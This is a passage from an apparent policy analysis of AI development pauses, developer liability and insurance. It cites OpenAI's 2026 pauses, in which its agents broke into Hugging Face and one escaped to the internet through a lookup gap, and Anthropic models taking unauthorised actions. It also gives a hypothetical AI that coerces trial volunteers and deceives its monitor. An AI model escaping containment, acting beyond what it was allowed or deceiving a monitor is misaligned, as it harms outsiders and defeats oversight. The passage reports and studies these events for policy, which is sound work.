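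Safety research can also make models more capable. A method that stops an agent from cheating on its tasks may make it better at doing them honestly, and customers will pay for that. If a pause bans research into better algorithms, somebody has to decide which experiments count as safety research. An official who is too strict will block the work the pause is meant to make time for, while a lenient one will let developers relabel ordinary research as safety research. At the least, a law should let researchers keep access to existing models and the computing power to study them, and specify who decides doubtful cases.

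### Catching up after a pause

Progress can build up during a pause. Suppose a pause stops large training runs for five years, but chips keep improving so that a dollar buys twice the computing power every two and a half years. At the end, the same budget buys four times as much. If researchers also keep cutting the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, that adds another factor of 243, and the first run after the pause could be equivalent to one almost a thousand times larger than the same budget would have bought before it. Developers might reach the level they would have reached without a pause, but in one jump, without having tested any of the models in between.

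Real developers would not catch up so completely, because some improvements come from building large models and seeing what works, and investors would put less money into chips that nobody could use for training. But in the worst case, a pause gains very little time and removes the gradual steps that let people notice problems early.

Regulators can deal with this by raising the limit slowly instead of removing it. If they let it double every six months, a thousandfold backlog takes five years to work through, and they can stop again if a model fails its tests. But a five-year pause then becomes ten years of restriction, and companies would press to shorten it the whole time. Karnofsky wanted a similar arrangement, in which the pause would end once it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would begin again before that stopped being true. He thought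 the whole sequence might take decades.

A pause with a fixed end date, as in the 2023 letter, lets companies plan, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Ending the pause only when developers meet a condition ties its length to its purpose, but someone has to judge whether they have met it. Developers will be tempted to say yes too soon if they judge themselves, while a panel that loses nothing from further delay may never say yes.

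### Past pauses

Scientists, governments and companies have all paused dangerous research before.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists feared creating new diseases | Certain gene-splicing experiments, voluntarily | A conference agreed on safety precautions |
| Gain-of-function research, October 2014 to December 2017 | Accidents in federal laboratories and worrying flu experiments | New US government funding | A new system for reviewing projects |
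| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and signs that a new model, Astra, could be a dangerous hacker | Two weeks of one stage of training, and other work for longer | OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An agent got onto the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI fixed the gap and cut off internet access |

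In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Laboratories complied, and the following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The American government turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

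Berg's pause passed nearly every check. It covered a few kinds of experiment that only a small number of laboratories could do, and most of those laboratories depended on public grants. The scientists knew what they wanted to do with the time, and the pause ended when they had done it. It also lasted only seven months, and no one yet had a product to sell. A pause in frontier AI would have to stop some of the world's most valuable companies for longer, over a danger they disagree about.

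Gain-of-function research can make a virus more infectious or deadlier, so that scientists can study how it might change in nature. The American pause on funding this research covered influenza, SARS and MERS. It affected about 20 projects, and officials later let about half of them continue. The government could enforce the pause easily because it was withholding its own money. For the same reason, it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop, and it had no power over scientists abroad. Agreeing on a way to review projects took more than three years, and the review covered only a few of them. Scientists still dispute whether that made anybody safer.

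### OpenAI's two pauses

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping research use of its frontier models wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it held back Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August.

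OpenAI used the time to separate risky programs from the internet and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so monitoring a $100 million job would cost another $20 million.

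People outside the company had to take most of this on trust. *OpenAI Hits the Brakes on Frontier Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some online commenters suspected the pause was a marketing exercise or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Liu also notes that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter and that investors were disappointed. This financial pressure makes it less likely that OpenAI stopped work for show, but it also gave the company a strong reason to start again soon.

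The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped that training run, and later stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

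Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Those 11 days seem to run from the day OpenAI stopped the first run. Condon dates the decision to stop the rest to 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than a week. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reporters also disagree about the date of the first pause. Condon puts it in July, probably because of the work that OpenAI stopped straight after the attack. If the start and end of a pause are this hard to establish, a regulator could not rely on press releases to enforce one.

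Both pauses led to changes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped some work after its own models took unauthorised actions, and had resumed most of it by September. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April.

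These halts worked best on faults that engineers could find and fix in days or weeks, such as a security hole in a network. They are poor evidence about a pause of several years to make superintelligence safe, because that would require discoveries that nobody can schedule. The halts do show that a frontier developer can stop and restart its main work without collapsing, at least when it expects to resume within weeks.

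On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. They want every developer to prove its safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds, but they have not yet specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

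## Making developers liable for harm

To order a pause, a government has to decide in advance which work is too dangerous. Under liability, the developer makes that decision and has to pay if the work hurts someone. Damages compensate victims, and expecting to pay damages also changes what a developer does before anything goes wrong.

### How the prospect of damages changes a decision

Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model can hack, and the results are worth $15 million to it. There is a 3% chance that the model will escape and do $1 billion of damage to other companies, so the expected loss is $30 million. Better isolation would cost $10 million and cut the chance of escape to 1%, reducing the expected loss to $10 million.

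| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Tests without better isolation | $15 million | $30 million |
| Negligence | Tests with better isolation | $5 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability | Cancels the test | Nothing | Nothing |

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. American courts often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a test would produce results worth $15 million to a developer, and isolating the test costs $10 million and reduces expected harm from $30 million to $10 million. The developer would be negligent if it skipped the isolation, but if it pays for the isolation, it owes nothing for the remaining $10 million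 of expected harm. It therefore runs the test, even though the isolation and the remaining harm together cost $20 million, which is more than the results are worth.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took care, so it cancels the test. Unlike a ban, strict liability still permits the test. If the results were worth $30 million, the developer would buy the isolation, run the test and compensate anyone it hurt.

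Carmakers may offer an example of how liability affects companies outside AI laboratories. BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and in 2026 both paused them, citing costs. In *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, Kessler (2026) is convinced that the real reason was liability, since a court would probably blame the driver for a crash under the older systems and the carmaker under the new ones. This is his inference, and the companies' explanation may be true. If he is right, liability made them more cautious but did not necessarily make the roads safer, because human drivers crash too.

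### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually understand their own work better than officials do, which favours liability. Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does, but OpenAI still took days to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe, and government scientists with secret intelligence may know more than developers about some dangers, such as engineered viruses. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*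 (2024) that a jury can study how a system failed, while an official writing rules has to guess beforehand. Studying the failure helps a court set damages, but it comes too late to prevent the first accident.

Liability works less well when the developer could not pay in full, as in the earlier example of a developer worth $800 billion that causes a $5 trillion loss. A safety rule applies before the harm, so it does not depend on what the developer could afford afterwards.

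A company may also escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. If the victims of $1 billion of harm have only a 40% chance of proving their case, the developer expects to pay $400 million and will reject some precautions that are worth their cost. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Even victims who know whom to sue may lose. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) says that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court, and proposes licensing AI engineers instead.

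Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones. The saving is large for driving, where there are millions of drivers, but it matters much less for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies would need inspecting. An agency with a budget of $200 million a year would cost 4% of the $5 billion expected annual loss from the $5 trillion catastrophe.

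Liability works well for a break-in at another company as far as knowledge and ability to pay are concerned, and the main difficulty is tracing the attacker. It fails for a catastrophe because the developer could not pay and there might be no working court. Shavell thought that many activities needed both liability and regulation. He also warned against excusing a company from damages just because it had followed the rules, since the company would then have no reason to do more than the rules required, even when it could do so cheaply.

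### What American law already covers

Most American liability law is state law, and judges made much of it. To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused a loss as a result. With AI, the hard part is often identifying a reasonable step that would have prevented the harm. Current law does not count declining to build the model as such a step, so negligence law cannot easily reach a project that is too dangerous even when run carefully.

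Product liability makes the seller of a defective product liable to the people it injures, including bystanders. The seller is strictly liable, however careful it was, when an item leaves the factory different from its design. For design defects, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have not settled whether software is a product, and they often refuse damages for purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Product liability would fit the Hugging Face break-in badly, because much of the company's cost was staff time and outside experts, and OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them.

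Users' families have brought several of the best-known AI lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether the app was a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI for negligence and product liability in August 2025.

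Outsiders have sued with mixed results. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia judge ruled against him in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a couple standing beside a parked vehicle in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. The woman died and the man was badly injured. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The verdict suggests that juries are willing to hold a company partly responsible even when a user was also careless.

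Criminal law is a poor substitute for civil liability because many offences require intent, which lawmakers defined with human criminals in mind. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made this point to senators on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He thought state liability law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices were flexible enough to support civil cases against AI companies, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

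### Bills in Congress

The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chaired that hearing, and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Reports differ on what a victim would have to prove against a developer. Roll Call reports that Hawley announced a bill about reckless design. *US senators push AI agent liability bill* (Yeh, 2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, says a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agents could hack.

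Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. Under the wording in Yeh's account, a similar case would depend mainly on whether the developer had contained its agents well enough.

An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. In October 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan's bill most directly targets externalities, since third parties have no contract with the developer. Any of these bills that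 Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Senators have also discussed a legal duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty like this resembles the one in negligence law, except that an official can enforce it before anyone is hurt. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. If that part were worded broadly enough to override ordinary state liability law too, victims could lose claims they have now.

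Some people want Congress to override state liability rules. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most, and that judges lack the technical expertise to apply the rules consistently. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published a reply arguing that he understates the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. His concern about small developers is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can afford lawyers in every state.

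### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply strict liability to standalone software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) compares this choice with the American argument for relying on product liability. Under the directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

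The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it was selling the product. That defence could matter a good deal for frontier models, which often fail in ways nobody has seen before.

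A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of what was left out. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 to help people and businesses harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove causation when they sued under national laws that require fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by another company's AI agents therefore still depends mostly on the law of its own country.

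### Weil's proposal

Under existing law, victims often have to prove negligence, and a bankrupt developer cannot pay for a catastrophe. Weil proposes to fill the first of these large gaps with strict liability and the second with punitive damages.

Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they do not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. It also rewards research into new safety methods. A negligence rule requires developers only to use well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Weil accepts that AI brings benefits to outsiders, but he would reward those with grants and prizes instead of letting developers leave others to bear the harm. American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and courts or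 a legislature could extend it to some AI development.

A common objection is that other people could often have prevented the harm too. Readers discussing *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI* argued that strict liability for a single party would leave everyone else with no reason to take precautions, and one asked whether it meant that the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing. Airlines and airports were better placed than Boeing to stop the hijackers. Courts can deal with much of this by dividing responsibility, as the jury did in the Tesla case, but this is harder when the other person at fault is a criminal whom nobody can find.

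Punitive damages are the more unusual part of Weil's plan. It would be too late to collect damages after a catastrophe, so he would make a developer pay for the risk of one after a near miss. A near miss is an incident that did limited damage but could easily have been a catastrophe.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot find enough volunteers, and tricks and coerces people into taking part. It also deceives another AI system meant to monitor it. One hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court then finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer pays for the risk as well as the harm.

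In this example, the developer expects to pay the full $2 billion only if every use of such a system leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one use in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. In general, the award has to equal the part of the expected loss that the developer would otherwise escape, divided by the probability that a near miss occurs and leads to an award.

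For the developer worth $800 billion, that part was $4.2 billion a year. If there is a 2% chance of a near miss each year, the award should be $4.2 billion divided by 0.02, or $210 billion. The developer could pay this, though it would lose more than a quarter of its value.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.4 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $210 billion | Yes, with more than a quarter of its value |
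| 0.5% | $840 billion | No |
| 0.1% | $4.2 trillion | No; it is worth less than a fifth of this |

An award of $210 billion would also change the company's decision on the $2 billion precaution, which it rejected because halving the chance of disaster saved it only $0.4 billion a year. If the precaution also halves the chance of a near miss, it saves the company another $2.1 billion in expected punitive damages. The total saving of $2.5 billion equals the benefit to society and exceeds the precaution's price, so the company buys it.

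Weil admits that his plan fails if developers expect few near misses. On these figures, the developer can pay the award only if the chance of a near miss is above about 0.5% a year, or one every 190 years. If $400 billion in claims would bankrupt it, as Baker supposes, the minimum is about 1.2%. The many incidents of 2026 suggest that near misses may be much more common than that, although a court would have to decide whether each incident could really have become a catastrophe. The worst case is a system that behaves well until it is able to do enormous damage, because courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

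Juries would also have to estimate a risk that experts cannot agree on. If a jury thought the yearly risk of catastrophe was 1% when it was 0.1%, the award in the example would rise from $210 billion to $2.1 trillion and bankrupt the developer. Weil replies that anyone who regulates AI has to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen the system fail. This is fair, but a bad verdict may put a company out of business, whereas a regulator can correct a bad estimate the following year.

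American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. The court did uphold punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use these damages to punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. Legislators could abolish the need to prove malice, but they could not override the constitutional limits. They might do better to collect the money as a civil penalty, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

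### Whether developers would hide the warning signs

If near misses are so expensive, a developer might try to eliminate them without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a filter costs $1 billion a year and halves the number of near misses by catching small failures before they reach anyone outside the company, but doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. The developer would buy it because it saves $2.1 billion a year in expected punitive damages. The public would then get fewer warnings while facing the same risk of catastrophe.

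Weil accepts that this could happen, though he sees no strong reason to expect it. He replies that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of a large one. Harm caused by an AI agent deceiving its monitor would qualify, because making agents honest would reduce both risks, but a chatbot's insult to a customer would not, because a filter for rude words does nothing to prevent catastrophe. With this limit, developers would gain less from superficial fixes.

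The reply is only partly convincing. It narrows which incidents lead to large awards, but a developer could still look for cheap ways to prevent those incidents. A court that knew about the filter could correct for it by doubling the award to $420 billion, because near misses would be half as common. But the court would need to know how many failures the filter had caught, and if the developer halved near misses again, the award would be more than the company was worth.

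Outright concealment is a simpler problem. If OpenAI had expected to pay $210 billion for admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it would have been strongly tempted to say nothing. According to Yeh, Ohm told the Senate hearing that the law does not require AI companies to report attacks on their frontier models or misuse of them by hostile groups. Weil's plan would need to require developers to report incidents, protect employees who report them, and set penalties for hiding an incident higher than the damages for admitting it.

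### What liability cannot reach

Even with both reforms, courts would be unable to address some harms. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible, because too many other decisions came between its release and the injury. Political disinformation is another such harm, because it may damage an election without giving any one person a legal claim. Weil thinks direct rules may be needed for models that anyone can download, and for security against foreign governments, which even a careful company may be unable to keep out.

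He also worries about executives who underestimate the risk and ignore the threat of damages. He would require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would also have to approve the risk.

Weil wrote his article in response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until Congress creates proper regulation. Weil wants liability at the centre, with regulation filling the gaps. For break-ins and fraud, he has the better case, because courts can measure the harm and developers can pay for it. For catastrophes, his plan depends on frequent warnings, accurate juries and a change in the law on punitive damages, so relying on it alone would be unwise.

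### The dispute of September 2026

Sacks objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, and he does not want to protect developers from lawsuits. He told Bloomberg that he agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that AI companies must answer for unsafe products and could face civil or even criminal cases. He considers making a safe product a basic duty and thinks companies should not ask for exemptions from antitrust law or liability in return. He was open to narrow rules on transparency and independent audits.

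Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, made a similar argument in an interview that Sacks shared. He has also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing for rules that would give a few companies control of AI policy, as Brock (2026) reports in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*. Lonsdale is a small investor in Anthropic, so he would benefit if the company succeeded.

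In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they do but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. Airlines face both lawsuits and detailed safety rules, and he thinks commercial flying would not be safe without the rules. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who points out that cars, drugs and financial services are also subject to government standards, compliance checks, accident investigations and liability.

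Marcus had already argued about this with Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley doubted that a new agency would work, because industries tend to gain control of the agencies that supervise them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus answered that a case can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

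Both had a point. A developer that knows what the law will be can respond to the threat of damages long before any case ends. But if nobody knows whether software is a product or who pays when an agent acts on its own, the threat stays vague until courts decide the first few cases. A statute could settle those questions in advance, which is why Weil also wants legislatures to act early.

Hawley now supports both approaches. Besides his liability bills, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they have pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

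Sacks is right that replacing liability is a real danger, because government approval sometimes protects a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that federal regulators had approved after a full review. A year later, it reached the opposite result for drugs. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and the court let her keep an award of about $6.7 million even though regulators had approved the drug's warning label. Congress could choose the drug rule for AI by stating in any approval law that a developer remains liable after its model is approved.

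## Making sure the damages can be paid

A developer that loses in court can pay no more than it owns. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof company, a developer worth $800 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, and outsiders bear 84% of the expected loss. The company's value is realistic, since Fortune valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026.

Lawmakers can arrange for somebody else to pay what the developer can't.

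| Arrangement | Who pays the rest | What it might add towards $5 trillion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Private insurers | About $20 billion | Too small for the worst losses |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers | Up to $3.2 trillion | Their value may collapse too |
| Nuclear-style pool | Insurers, then every operator up to a cap | About $16 billion at nuclear levels | The industry pays nothing above the cap |
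| Government backstop | Taxpayers | Whatever lawmakers agree to | Encourages risk unless developers pay for it |

### Compulsory insurance

Nearly every American state makes car owners carry liability insurance, and Weil wants a similar rule for frontier developers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that an insurer is a better judge of safety than an auditor the developer picks and pays, because an insurer that misjudges the risk has to pay the claims.

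Insurance can also make people careless, since they lose less when something goes wrong. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways insurers counter it: they make clients bear part of each loss, set each client's premium separately, inspect the client's work, make safety rules a condition of cover, and refuse claims from clients who broke those rules. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the research.

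Insurers normally set prices from past claims. If two in every 1,000 houses burn down each year and each costs $300,000 to replace, an insurer must charge at least $600 a year per house to cover its losses. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes. Weil argues that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and that they insured satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. They could base their first prices on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how customers use the model, and charge more where the evidence is limited.

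Suppose an insurer sells a developer $20 billion of cover and estimates the yearly chance of a full claim at between 0.1% and 1%. To be safe, it charges for the higher figure, which comes to $200 million. The developer then spends $50 million on better containment and lets outside testers examine it. The insurer lowers its estimate to between 0.1% and 0.3% and charges $60 million, so the developer saves $140 million on its premium after spending $50 million.

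The US government's terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys a port. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes doing the same for AI. This would help insurers estimate the size of a loss more than its probability.

Insurers could also demand changes inside the laboratory. Fire insurers paid when buildings burned, so in 1894 they backed a bureau to test electrical equipment. The bureau grew into Underwriters Laboratories. Under Weil's plan, a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model would trigger a new assessment. An insurer could have refused to cover OpenAI's hacking tests until the company isolated them properly.

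But insurers don't always do this work well. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, rewarding box-ticking and even encouraging clients to hide information. According to Semafor, insurers misjudged the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s and lost heavily before raising premiums and narrowing cover. Insurance also depends on a real threat of lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that never has to pay damages has nothing to insure.

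### What insurers sell now

Many insurers are reducing their coverage of AI. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that the company that writes much of the American industry's standard wording introduced an optional exclusion in 2026 for losses arising from generative AI. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, writes that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. Other insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors.

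AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI could not get as much coverage as lawsuits against it could require, and Anthropic used some of its own money for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to EconoFact. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

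Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which is less than a quarter of the $5 trillion loss and must also cover hurricanes and car crashes. Existing policies also almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which an AI catastrophe might well involve.

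For the developer worth $800 billion, another $20 billion of insurance would reduce the share of the damage that falls on outsiders from 84% to 83.6%. If a start-up worth $1 billion did $20 billion of damage, the same policy would pay for all of it. Compulsory insurance bought on the ordinary market therefore makes the most difference for smaller developers.

### Requiring more cover

In 2023 the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey suggested requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guessed that liability would provide only about a tenth of the ideal incentive. But he worried most about overconfident laboratories, and he thought the cost of medium-sized accidents might restrain a company that dismissed the danger of extinction.

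McCluskey hoped that insurers would at first ask more than $10 billion for a policy and, eighteen months later, sell several for $3 billion each. He hoped this would delay AGI by a year or two and encourage more safety research. He gave this scenario a 10% chance, and a 55% chance that some research would escape the rule because lawmakers would struggle to define which research needed insurance. The $10 billion figure is also five times Trout's estimate of what the market can supply. A rule that accepted proof of assets instead of insurance would change little for a company worth $800 billion.

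Trout would require developers to insure only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would push the main developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would be insuring itself. A single mutual would have no rival to undercut. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that the mutual enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool the cost of safety research.

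A mutual could also raise money from investors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay a good rate of interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Bonds for AI disasters would probably have to pay a good deal more than bonds for hurricanes, because investors can study a century of storms but have no comparable record for AI.

### Shared residual liability

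*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making all frontier developers responsible for damages that one of them cannot pay. A court would first find a developer liable in the usual way. That developer would pay until it had nothing left, and the others would split the rest.

Friedman's plan is modeled on the guaranty funds that American states set up for insurance. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims. These funds work partly because states limit how much a customer can recover and how much each insurer must contribute in a year, usually to 1% or 2% of its premiums. Friedman's plan, by contrast, could take everything a developer owns.

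If five developers are worth $800 billion each, together they can pay $4 trillion of the $5 trillion loss. The uncovered share falls from 84% to 20%, and the expected loss to outsiders falls from $4.2 billion a year to $1 billion.

The developer that causes the disaster still loses no more than its own $800 billion, so it has no more reason to be careful than before. But the other four now have a reason to care what it does. If each of the five has a 0.1% chance of causing such a disaster, each expects to lose about $4 billion a year, up from $0.8 billion. Suppose a monitoring method costs $1.5 billion a year to develop and halves the risk at every laboratory that uses it. Under ordinary liability, it saves its inventor only $0.4 billion a year, so nobody develops it. Under shared liability, an inventor that shares it with the other four saves $2 billion a year.

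All of this assumes the companies keep their value, which is doubtful for the reason Baker gave. A $5 trillion disaster could also lead governments to ban the product, and all five companies would then try to sell their data centres at the same time.

| Value left after the disaster | Uncovered share with one firm | Uncovered share with five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 20% |
| 50% | 92% | 60% |
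| 25% | 96% | 80% |
| 10% | 98% | 92% |

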